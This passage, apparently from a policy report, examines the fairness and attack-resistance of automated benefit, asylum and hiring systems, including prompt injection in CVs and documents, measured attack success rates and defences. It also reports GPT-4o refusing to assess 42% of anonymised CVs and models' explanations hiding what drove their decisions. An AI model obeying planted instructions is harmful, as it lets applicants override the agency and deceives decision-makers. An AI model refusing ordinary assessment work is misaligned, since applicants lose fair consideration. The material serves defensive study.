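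Civil-liberties groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law did not make the system transparent or verifiable enough. Without the model and the indicators, nobody outside government could check whether a flag was justified. The court was also concerned that SyRI might discriminate, because the authorities had used it only in what they called problem districts.

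The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Parliament later passed a broader law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets partnerships of public bodies pool personal data.

The Dutch and British rulings are compatible because the British tribunal decided whether one man could have certain documents, while the Dutch court decided whether the state could run such a secretive system at all. Article 8 also applies in Britain, so DWP could win a freedom-of-information case and still lose a human rights case about the same model. The Public Law Project has written to DWP on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity, with eight possible grounds for a legal challenge to DWP's automated systems. It argues that their use may breach human rights, data protection and equality law.

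### Options between secrecy and full publication

An agency can publish a model's purpose and error rates but withhold its weights, as DWP partly did in its fairness assessment. Campaigners can then challenge the system as a whole, but an individual still cannot find out why it flagged her. The figures may also help some fraudsters. A gang that invents claimants could make them 35–44 rather than 55–65, because the younger group attracts fewer checks. A real claimant gains much less from knowing this, because her identity documents would contradict a false age.

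Another option is to show the whole model to an independent auditor. DWP did something similar for the IMA, which could publish only a general description of the assurances it received, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. An auditor could keep the weights secret and still publish the model's error rates, as measured by the auditor, for each group, which would give outsiders something to examine.

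An agency has less need for secrecy if it uses features that are hard to fake, such as wages reported by employers. But it has to consider who might do the faking. A Colombian family could not easily disguise its home from an interviewer, but an official could type in a different answer.

Random checks work even if everyone knows about them, but they are a weak deterrent on their own. Suppose a cheat knows that a false claim for £500 will pass the model, and that the agency checks one such claim in 50 at random. He would gain £490 on average before any penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed £24,500 to make the claim unprofitable. If the agency checks one in ten, a penalty of just over £4,500 is enough, but five times as many honest people face a check.

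Even a small number of random checks can show whether disclosure does any harm. Suppose an agency randomly checks 2,000 claims that its model rates as low-risk and finds 40 frauds. It then publishes more about the model and randomly checks another 2,000 low-rated claims. If it finds 80 frauds, cheats have probably learned to evade the model, and the agency has evidence for keeping more of it secret. If it again finds about 40, there is little sign that publication has helped them.

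## What changes when a language model reads the case?

Fraud models such as DWP's score data about a claim. A language model can also read a letter, an interview transcript or a CV. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and this ability lets it summarise, sort or score documents. An applicant can then change the input in many more ways. In the invented fraud model she could change two numbers by 0.1 each, but she can add any sentence she likes to a letter.

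### Summaries, consultations and job applications

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has piloted a language model that summarises interviews with asylum seekers (Home Office, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). Specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the staff who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. Staff cannot use the tool to decide a claim, according to a minister's answer about its early use (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026).

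A summary can still influence the decision. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reports a legal opinion that the Home Office's tools create new text for the official to consider, instead of just indexing the evidence. If the summary leaves out an applicant's account of her arrest, the official may never look for it.

Other public bodies use language models to analyse replies to consultations. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tried its tool, Consult, on replies to a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* says that officials will soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every reply, though they will still review the themes it finds. By February 2026, five English councils had begun testing a similar tool on replies about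 local plans, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026).

An agency could use the same technology to sort letters by urgency or rank job applicants. Most of the relevant experiments concern hiring, because private employers already screen CVs this way.

### Why a document can give orders

An agency gives the model a prompt containing its own instructions, such as a request to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the applicant's document. In a prompt injection, somebody plants words in the document that the model follows as if the agency had written them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

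Databases once had a similar weakness, because text typed into a web form could act as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C explains that a language model doesn't separate the two, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed.

He also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. A block could stop messages from honest people too. For example, a claimant might ask an agency to ignore her last letter because she gave the wrong date, and the agency should follow that instruction.

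### Planted text and accidental cues

A model can also react to details that should not matter, such as a name, a dialect or clumsy English. Testers measure both weaknesses by changing a document and comparing the results. Let s(x) be the score for document x. For planted text t, the usual measure is the success rate:

share of documents for which s(x + t) > s(x).

For a name, it is often the average difference between two versions of the same document:

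average of s(x with name A) − s(x with name B).

An average can hide changes in individual decisions. If changing a woman's name to a man's turns ten acceptances out of 100 into refusals and ten refusals into acceptances, the average difference is zero even though 20 decisions changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of those changes may be random, so a tester should also submit identical documents twice.

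In both the security test and the fairness test, a good reader would ignore the change. This applies the requirement of robustness along sensitive directions to text. A security test has to look for the worst case, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep the best one, while a fairness test has to cover the names and dialects that applicants really have. Software can delete a name, but a dialect shapes the wording of a person's whole account, so removing it means rewriting her evidence.

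The likeness ends completely when the planted text makes a false claim about something relevant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software found hidden text in about 1% of them, such as white letters on a white page. More than 90% of these cases contained no instruction. The applicants had mostly hidden lists of skills, with some invented experience and phrases copied from job advertisements. A model that counts a hidden qualification is using relevant information, and the agency's problem is that nobody has checked whether the applicant really has that qualification.

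Some applicants were already hiding keywords in their CVs to get past older software in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. The share of CVs with hidden text rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025 in the dataset with the longest history. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

### How often planted instructions work

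*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had two models rank ten CVs for an IT support job. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from source files, a task closer to summarising a case. *INFUSE* (2026) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested agents, models that can also operate other software. The attacks differed, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable between studies.

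| Study | Task | Success rate of planted text |
|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, March 2026 | Agents in a public attack contest | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| Baxi and colleagues, June 2026 | Ranking equally good CVs, one with a planted order | GPT-4o-mini: 60%; DeepSeek-V3.2: 85% |
| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | Agents carrying out tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4%; GPT-5.4: 12.6%; GPT-5: 26.3% |
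| *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, November 2026 | Writing documents from source files | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%; GPT-4o: 55.8%; three small open models: 84–90% |

Some recent models resist attacks much better than older ones, but an agency cannot assume that a newer or larger model is safer. In the *INFUSE* tests, GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%. An attack can also do damage without taking control of the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely followed the planted instructions, but its score for completing the real task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

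As with repeated benefit claims, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against a group that keeps trying. In the contest, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. A gang probing DWP's secret fraud model has to file real claims, but if an agency uses a commercial language model, the gang can buy access to the same model and practise in private.

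Success also depends on the kind of attack. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions almost never worked, and attempts to make it suppress information worked 5% of the time. Its average attack success rate of 10.7% must therefore come largely from falsification, in which planted text adds false information to the finished document. If the average weights five kinds of attack equally, falsification succeeded about 45% of the time. Falsification always succeeded against GPT-4o.

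In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, planted text moved weaker candidates above stronger ones. In one version, five of the ten CVs showed ten years' experience and five showed five years'. When one of the less experienced candidates planted an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that CV up 6.5 places on average. The average starting place of the five less experienced candidates could not have been worse than eighth, so those who cheated finished, on average, in first or second place. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, but with this model and attack they usually did. When the CVs were equally good, the advantage shrank as more candidates cheated and nearly vanished once about 80% did.

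Attack success rates should also be compared with results when nobody cheats. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that simple hidden instructions led models to accept up to 100% of research papers, but many of the models accepted more than 95% without them. In a small test of GPT-4o, *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect because the reviews were already positive. In a larger benchmark of 898 papers and 12 models, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions often raised the ratings of low-scoring papers enough for acceptance.

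### What happens when only the name changes

The experiment closest to a benefits decision is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026). Lukk wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, gave them names typical of different groups, and submitted them to 14 models. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower than white ones. The same models favoured minorities when rating requests but disadvantaged one minority group when ranking them, though both effects were small.

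The models also divided $10,000 among applicants. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the requests also told different stories, which disguised the test, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. An agency that tests a model only with applications that are identical except for the names could therefore miss a gap that appears in real use.

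The applicants' stories mattered far more than their names. Applicants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose hardship was caused by their own choice, such as quitting a job. Applicants with a stigmatised cause, such as a drinking problem, received $795 more if they described steps to recover. In surveys, people judge need in a similar way. But if the law bases a benefit only on income, neither names nor blame are relevant, and applicants who know how to tell a sympathetic story gain an advantage.

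*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups or between men and women showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. An agency can counter that bias by shuffling the order.

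This is good evidence that names now have little effect in simple tests, at least in these models. But the study used only 12 basic applications in each field, and its short prompts left out the details that a real employer or agency would add. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what the most obvious tests were for, the models identified them as fairness tests 89% of the time.

Older models also show that the direction of bias can depend on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to suggest salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. The models suggested salaries 1–3% higher for the male versions, partly because the researchers had also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". Studies that ask for a score instead of a salary often find that models favour women.

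### Does it help to tell the model to be fair?

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four instructions against discrimination in hiring on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, the instructions left almost no difference between groups. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference to these gaps.

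The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An official who reads such an explanation to check for discrimination would see only plausible comments about skills and experience.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, got a similar result with Japanese CVs and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Deleting the name removed almost all of the gap, but this was inevitable because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name. Even with the names deleted,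 the models gave different scores to the two identical CVs in 17% of pairs. For an individual applicant, this random variation could matter more than the average gender gap.

Real documents contain other clues. Karvonen and Marks removed names but added membership of a college's alumni group, and the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. They had more success with a change inside the model. For each layer, they recorded the model's internal activity on texts about Black and white people, or about men and women, and found the direction u in which the two averages differed. They then moved every document to the midpoint b along that direction:

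v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the model's internal activity and v·u is its position along u. If v·u is 5 and b is 2, the change subtracts 3 in that direction and leaves everything else alone. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, including those due to college membership. It cost one model 3.7 points on a general knowledge test and the others about 1 point or less. An agency needs access to the model's internals to do this, which most commercial suppliers do not give.

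### Dialect, translation and fluency

Models can also infer a person's background from how she writes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when the text named their race, but judged people who wrote in African American English negatively. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between dialects grew when a model compared two texts directly. The gap grew further when the prompt named the dialect, in contrast to the earlier work. An agency may therefore treat dialect speakers worse if it ranks applications against each other than if it scores each one separately.

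Testing dialect is harder than testing names, because two versions of a sentence must mean exactly the same thing. Translation raises the same difficulty. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign paper, argues that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English creates further risks of error and misinterpretation. We cannot tell from the Home Office's overall figure of 9% whether the faulty summaries came disproportionately from interviews in one language. The department could find out by recording the interview language and interpreter for each summary that its specialists reject.

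### Applications that a machine wrote

Applicants can use language models too. Someone with a strong case and poor written English may gain most, since she can now produce a clear letter without paying an adviser. This could narrow the differences in how hard it is for applicants to adapt. But people without a good internet connection, or who don't know what the agency is looking for, may fall further behind. If an agency scores the quality of the writing and has a fixed number of grants, every applicant who improves her letter lowers the ranking of someone who did not.

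The applicant's choice of writing tool might also affect the score. Baxi and colleagues cite research on self-preferencing, in which a model favours text it generated. An agency can test for this by having several models rewrite the same genuine applications without changing any facts, then comparing the scores. Applicants also risk submitting false details added by a language model, and the person who signs the form is responsible for them.

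Software that claims to detect machine-written text is a poor response. Li and colleagues cite evidence that neither people nor detectors can reliably identify machine-written reviews without too many false alarms. Some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, which puts people writing in a second language at particular risk because they tend to use common words. In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, so an agency would need to test a current one on its own applicants' writing. A benefits agency also has little reason to care who worded a claim, and even a perfect detector would not show whether the claim is true.

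### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to tell the model to ignore any instructions in the document. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) reports that this kind of defence lowered attack success rates in CV screening by about 2 to 12 percentage points, in one case only from 53.8% to 51.2%. David C recommends marking clearly which part of the prompt is data, and notes that developers can train models to prioritise the real instructions. He expects these methods to make attacks harder but not to stop them.

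Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. David C repeats the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. A claimant cannot approve her own payment, so a model that reads her letter should not be able to approve the payment either.

An agency can also use the model only to extract facts. The model fills in fixed fields, such as monthly rent and the date a job ended, and gives the passage that supports each entry. Ordinary software then applies the legal rule. A planted instruction to approve the claim has no field to go into, and the software that makes the decision doesn't receive the claimant's name or dialect. The model can still copy a false figure, as the falsification attacks show, or misread an unusual phrase, so the agency has to check important entries against other records.

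Hidden text leaves traces that software can find by comparing what a file contains with what appears on the page. On Zhang and colleagues' CVs, two standard prompt-injection detectors found no more than 7% of the hidden text, and a third found 87% but also flagged nearly every honest CV. The researchers' own detector, which looks for tiny or invisible lettering, took 1.35 seconds per CV, and about 86% of its flags were right. It flagged 793 of 62,029 CVs, and about 110 of those flagged were probably innocent. The wrong flags often came from decorative templates or file-conversion software. An agency should therefore ask flagged applicants for a clean copy, or read only the visible page, instead of rejecting them.

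Even removing names to protect applicants can harm them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a standard privacy label, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the CVs. An agency that treated a refusal as a low score would penalise those applicants.

Human review catches some of what these measures miss, but it takes time. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office says its summaries save 23 minutes per case, but an official who reads the whole transcript to check the summary loses much of that time. Without the specialists' check, a 9% fault rate would mean about 90 bad summaries in every 1,000 cases. An official who reads only the summary can spot a contradiction or an odd claim, but cannot notice a missing fact. The applicant can notice one if the agency shows her the summary in a language she understands and lets her correct it before anyone decides her case.

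## How can a public body show that a system is both robust and fair?

After choosing its safeguards, a public body still has to convince a regulator, court or auditor that they work. Several laws and policies now call for evidence of fairness or of resistance to attack. They mostly treat the two separately, and they leave agencies to design the tests.

### Bias and attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to train and test them on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could damage people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases.

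The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to maintain accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as it is in use. It uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is close to ordinary reliability. It covers resistance to attack under cybersecurity, in a paragraph that names both poisoning and evasion.

That paragraph is about attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses. The phrase clearly covers a hacker who corrupts the training data. It fits a caseworker who falsifies labels less well, because she has permission to enter them, and it may not cover a claimant who understates her savings on an ordinary form. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in these provisions. An agency should therefore base its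 threat model on the fraud it actually faces, even if the Act's wording may not cover all of it.

The Act links bias and robustness most clearly in its rules on feedback loops. If a system keeps learning while in use, Article 15 requires its developer to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against one group and then learns from its own past recommendations.

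A fraud agency can create a feedback loop when it uses its past findings to decide whom to check. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks a year and divides them between two groups in proportion to the frauds it recorded the year before. In both groups 10% of claims are fraudulent, but prejudice gave one group 700 of the first year's checks. The agency finds 70 frauds in that group and 30 in the other, so it allocates 700 and 300 checks again the next year, and every year after that. Dividing frauds by checks would show that the rate is 10% in both groups, but only if the agency picks claims at random within each group.

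If an agency released a newly trained version of its model every year, Article 10 would apply to the data used to develop each version, even if the agency argued that the model does not "continue to learn". The article requires developers to check for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

Neither article requires each group's error rates under attack. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, lists documented error rates, robustness tests and cybersecurity tests as separate items. An agency could have all three and still not know whether an attack harms one group more than another.

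### Which services the Act covers, and from when

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The entry on credit scoring makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on public benefits has no such exception.

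The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a caseworker then decides, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Other examples are systems that rank applicants for social housing or divide up limited hours of home care. On this reasoning, Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been high-risk, and so would DWP's advances model if Britain were in the EU.

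The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) treat tools that translate applications or summarise medical reports as exempt. For summaries, the caseworker must still review the relevant information in the reports. A court might draw these lines differently, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

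The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. An agency that launches a benefits model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply to it.

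Legislators cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a system meeting an official standard also meets the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Agencies still have no official European standard for testing bias or robustness under the Act.

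### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. A 2025 article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that the Department for Work and Pensions will struggle to show due regard if it cannot explain how an algorithm contributed to a decision.

The public sector equality duty can require an agency to test a system for bias. In the *Bridges* case in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the police from checking.

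The equality duty sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be, although a large gap could support a separate claim of unlawful discrimination. It also has no specific provision on attackers. But if an agency tightens an identity check to keep out impostors and the change wrongly locks out more people in one group, the duty applies to that decision like any other.

American federal policy on AI comes largely from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In April 2025 it directed federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include decisions about civil rights and about access to housing, education and other programmes (ML Strategies, 2025). The safeguards include testing before launch, continued monitoring and human oversight, and agencies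 must disclose any waivers they grant (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). An agency that cannot properly reduce a system's risks must stop using it.

In a second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies to update their purchasing rules for language models by 11 March 2026. Its principles concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so a supplier could satisfy them without comparing error rates between groups. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Both memos are addressed to federal agencies, but the unemployment offices in Michigan and California that wrongly accused people or stopped their payments are state agencies.

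### Testing both properties on the same claims

An agency can satisfy most of these rules with separate fairness and security reports. Testing fairness and security together is more informative because it shows who is affected by the errors when somebody attacks the system.

The test starts with a written threat model. For a benefits agency, this should set out which fields an applicant can alter and by how much, how often she can apply, and what she knows about the decision rule. An organised gang and a dishonest insider each need a separate threat model. The agency should also set its limits before it sees any results. It might decide that the system may flag at most 5% of honest claimants in any group and must catch at least 40% of frauds in every group, even under attack. These limits are policy choices that the law does not set.

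Next, the testers measure each group's false-positive and true-positive rates on recent claims that the model did not learn from. They then repeat the measurements under attack. To test evasion, they alter the fraudulent claims as far as the threat model allows and run them through the finished model. Testing for poisoning takes more work, because they have to corrupt some of the training records, retrain the model and test the new version on clean claims.

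Finally, they test the effects of a distribution shift using claims from a later period, another region or a new version of the form. These invented results show what a joint test can reveal.

| | Ordinary claims | Fraudsters alter their claims | Same attack, lower threshold | Claims from a later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims flagged, group A | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| Honest claims flagged, group B | 6% | 6% | 17% | 9% |
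| Frauds caught, group A | 60% | 25% | 58% | 55% |
| Frauds caught, group B | 50% | 23% | 49% | 35% |

Under attack, the gap between the two groups in the share of frauds caught shrinks from ten percentage points to two. An agency that reported only the gap could present this as an improvement, although the model now misses about three-quarters of frauds in both groups. Agencies should therefore also publish the share of frauds caught in each group.

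The attack leaves honest people's results unchanged at first, since only fraudsters alter their claims. Honest people are harmed when the agency responds by lowering the threshold. This restores most of the lost detection, but it nearly triples the share of honest claimants flagged in each group, to 17% in group B. The lower threshold would pass a security test that ignored honest claimants, and a fairness test on ordinary claims at the old threshold would not show the increase.

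### Why some checks have to be random

These measurements require claims whose true outcome the agency knows. Flagged claims alone are not enough, because they leave out the frauds the model missed and the honest claims it passed.

The agency therefore needs a random control sample of unflagged claims, such as the one DWP uses for its advances model, and has to weight it correctly. Suppose a group submits 10,000 claims and the model flags 600, of which 300 are fraudulent. The agency checks one in 20 of the other 9,400 claims and finds 10 frauds and 460 honest claims. Each of these stands for 20 claims, so the model missed about 200 frauds and correctly passed about 9,200 honest claims. The true-positive rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%, and the false-positive rate is 300 out of 9,500, or 3.2%. Without the weights, the agency would calculate rates of 97% and 39%.

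The estimated false-positive rate is more reliable than the estimated true-positive rate, which, as before, can change a great deal with a few more or fewer frauds in a small sample. If the agency had found 5 frauds in the sample, or 16, the estimated false-positive rate would have stayed between 3.1% and 3.2%, because nearly all unflagged claims would still be honest.

### How many cases are enough?

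Suppose the model wrongly flags 6% of honest people in one group and 3% in another. A small test could easily miss this difference. The usual formula for the number of honest people needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 0.06 and 0.03,

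n = 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009 ≈ 745.

The agency needs about 750 honest people in each group. The model would wrongly flag about 45 of them in one group and 22 or 23 in the other. With only 200 in each group, the agency would have about a 30% chance of detecting the difference, so a finding of "no significant difference" from an audit of that size is weak evidence of fairness.

If a tenth of claims are fraudulent, the agency needs about 830 randomly chosen claims from each group to find 750 honest people. A random sample of all claimants would need almost 17,000 people to include that many from a minority that makes up 5% of claimants, so the agency should draw a separate sample from each group. It may not have to investigate them all if officials already check every flagged claim, because a smaller control sample is then enough to estimate how many of the unflagged claims are honest.

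Even testing 750 people per group can only establish that a gap exists. If the measured gap were three percentage points, the true gap could plausibly be from about one to five. Measuring it to within one point would take about 3,300 honest people per group.

Comparing detection rates requires far more claims, because frauds are rare. To distinguish a true-positive rate of 60% from one of 50%, the agency needs about 385 frauds in each group. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, it needs to check about 7,700 randomly chosen claims per group.

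Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an agency makes ten independent comparisons and no real differences exist, it still has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. A stricter standard for each comparison prevents this but raises the 750 to about 1,265. An agency that wants to examine combinations, such as older women born abroad, may have to pool several years of claims.

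### When some of the answers are wrong

An outside auditor often cannot inspect a model and has to rely on its owner's answers about test cases. Some answers may be wrong because of a logging fault, or because the owner ran an old version of the model. Owners may also have reason to present a system favourably.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents an audit that estimates the gap in selection rates between groups and can tolerate many wrong answers. For each question, the auditor picks one person from each group, and the owner reports only the difference between the two decisions. The answer is 1 if the model flags only the first person, −1 if it flags only the second, and 0 if it treats them the same.

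The average answer over many random pairs equals the gap. If the model flags 12% of one group and 6% of the other, a random pair gives 1 about 11.3% of the time and −1 about 5.3% of the time, so the average is 0.06.

The auditor needs fewer questions if she keeps a list of the answer patterns that a model of this type could produce. After each answer she crosses out the patterns that conflict with it, and asks about a new pair only if the remaining patterns differ on it.

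A single wrong answer could make her cross out the correct pattern, so she asks about many similar pairs and accepts the most common answer. If 40% of answers are wrong, the majority of nine answers is right about 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Similar pairs do not always have the same true answer, however. If a share ρ of them differ from the original pair and a share p of the answers are corrupted, the share of misleading answers can be as high as

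β = ρ + (1 − ρ)p.

The method needs β to be below one half. Ajarra and Basu treat this as automatic when the corruption rate p is below one half, but β also depends on ρ, the share of similar pairs whose true answers differ. With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, β is 0.52 and the majority could be wrong. At 40% corruption, β is below one half only if more than five-sixths of similar pairs have the same true answer.

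The proof also requires many repetitions. For N questions and a risk of failure δ, the auditor needs

2/(1 − 2β)² × ln(2N/δ)

answers to each question. With 100 questions, a 5% risk and perfectly similar pairs, that is 26 answers per question at 10% corruption and 415 at 40%. This is practical for software that can score thousands of invented cases, but hardly for an audit in which an official has to look up each answer.

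The method held up well in the experiments. On a linear model trained on COMPAS data, a 40% corruption rate raised the error in the estimated gap only from 0.019 to 0.021, averaged over five runs. The error of a rival method, which tries to reconstruct the whole model from its outputs, rose from zero to 0.074. An error of 0.021 is about two percentage points, which matters little if the gap is 20 points but a great deal if it is three.

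The audit measures how often the model flags people, not how often it flags them wrongly. An auditor could measure wrongful flags by limiting the audit to people whom a careful investigation has cleared, because the gap in selection rates among honest people is the gap in false-positive rates. The random control sample would supply such people.

The design might also suit an agency that wants to keep its model secret, because the auditor sees comparisons instead of individual decisions. But this protection is partial, because an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions.

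### When nobody recorded the group

None of these tests can compare ethnic groups if the agency does not know anyone's ethnicity. Missing answers are especially damaging when flagged people are less willing to give them. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 6% in a minority and 3% in the majority. In the majority, flagged and unflagged people are equally likely to answer a question about ethnicity. In the minority, 60% of unflagged people answer, but only 30% of wrongly flagged people do. The minority's measured rate is then 3.1%, and the gap almost disappears. A larger sample would only make the agency more confident in the wrong result, so it should ask about ethnicity before it makes a decision.

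European law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not age, sex or nationality. The AI Act originally let the developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to agencies that use a system somebody else developed, but it does not require those agencies to look for bias.

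An agency may use this data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must limit access, record why it needs the data, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the normal retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion makes the test harder to repeat, even though gaps between groups can change from year to year. An agency may have to collect the data again each time.

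Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could be a problem for an outside auditor. The auditor could write the test and have the agency run it and hand over only the totals. She would then again depend on the agency's answers, so she should ask to watch the test or repeat part of it on the agency's premises.

### Testing the officials as well as the model

Agencies often present human review as a safeguard against a model's mistakes. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores and to look for familiar patterns of fraud. He sees these habits as predictable under pressure and wants audits to examine how staff use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

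Human review can widen a gap in the model's error rates. Suppose the model wrongly flags 3% of honest people in group A and 6% in group B. Officials then clear 80% of those wrongly flagged in group A but only 60% in group B, perhaps because more people in group B lack the documents that officials expect. The agency ends up wrongly refusing 0.6% of honest claimants in group A and 2.4% in group B. Group B's error rate is twice group A's before review and four times group A's after it, so an audit should measure the rates at both stages.

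An agency can check whether officials' decisions are right by having a second official decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the first decision or the model's score. It can also put test cases with known answers in the queue. Two officials may agree because both made the same mistake, such as treating a missing payslip as a sign of fraud, so the agency should also compare some decisions with evidence that neither official had, such as employers' records obtained later.

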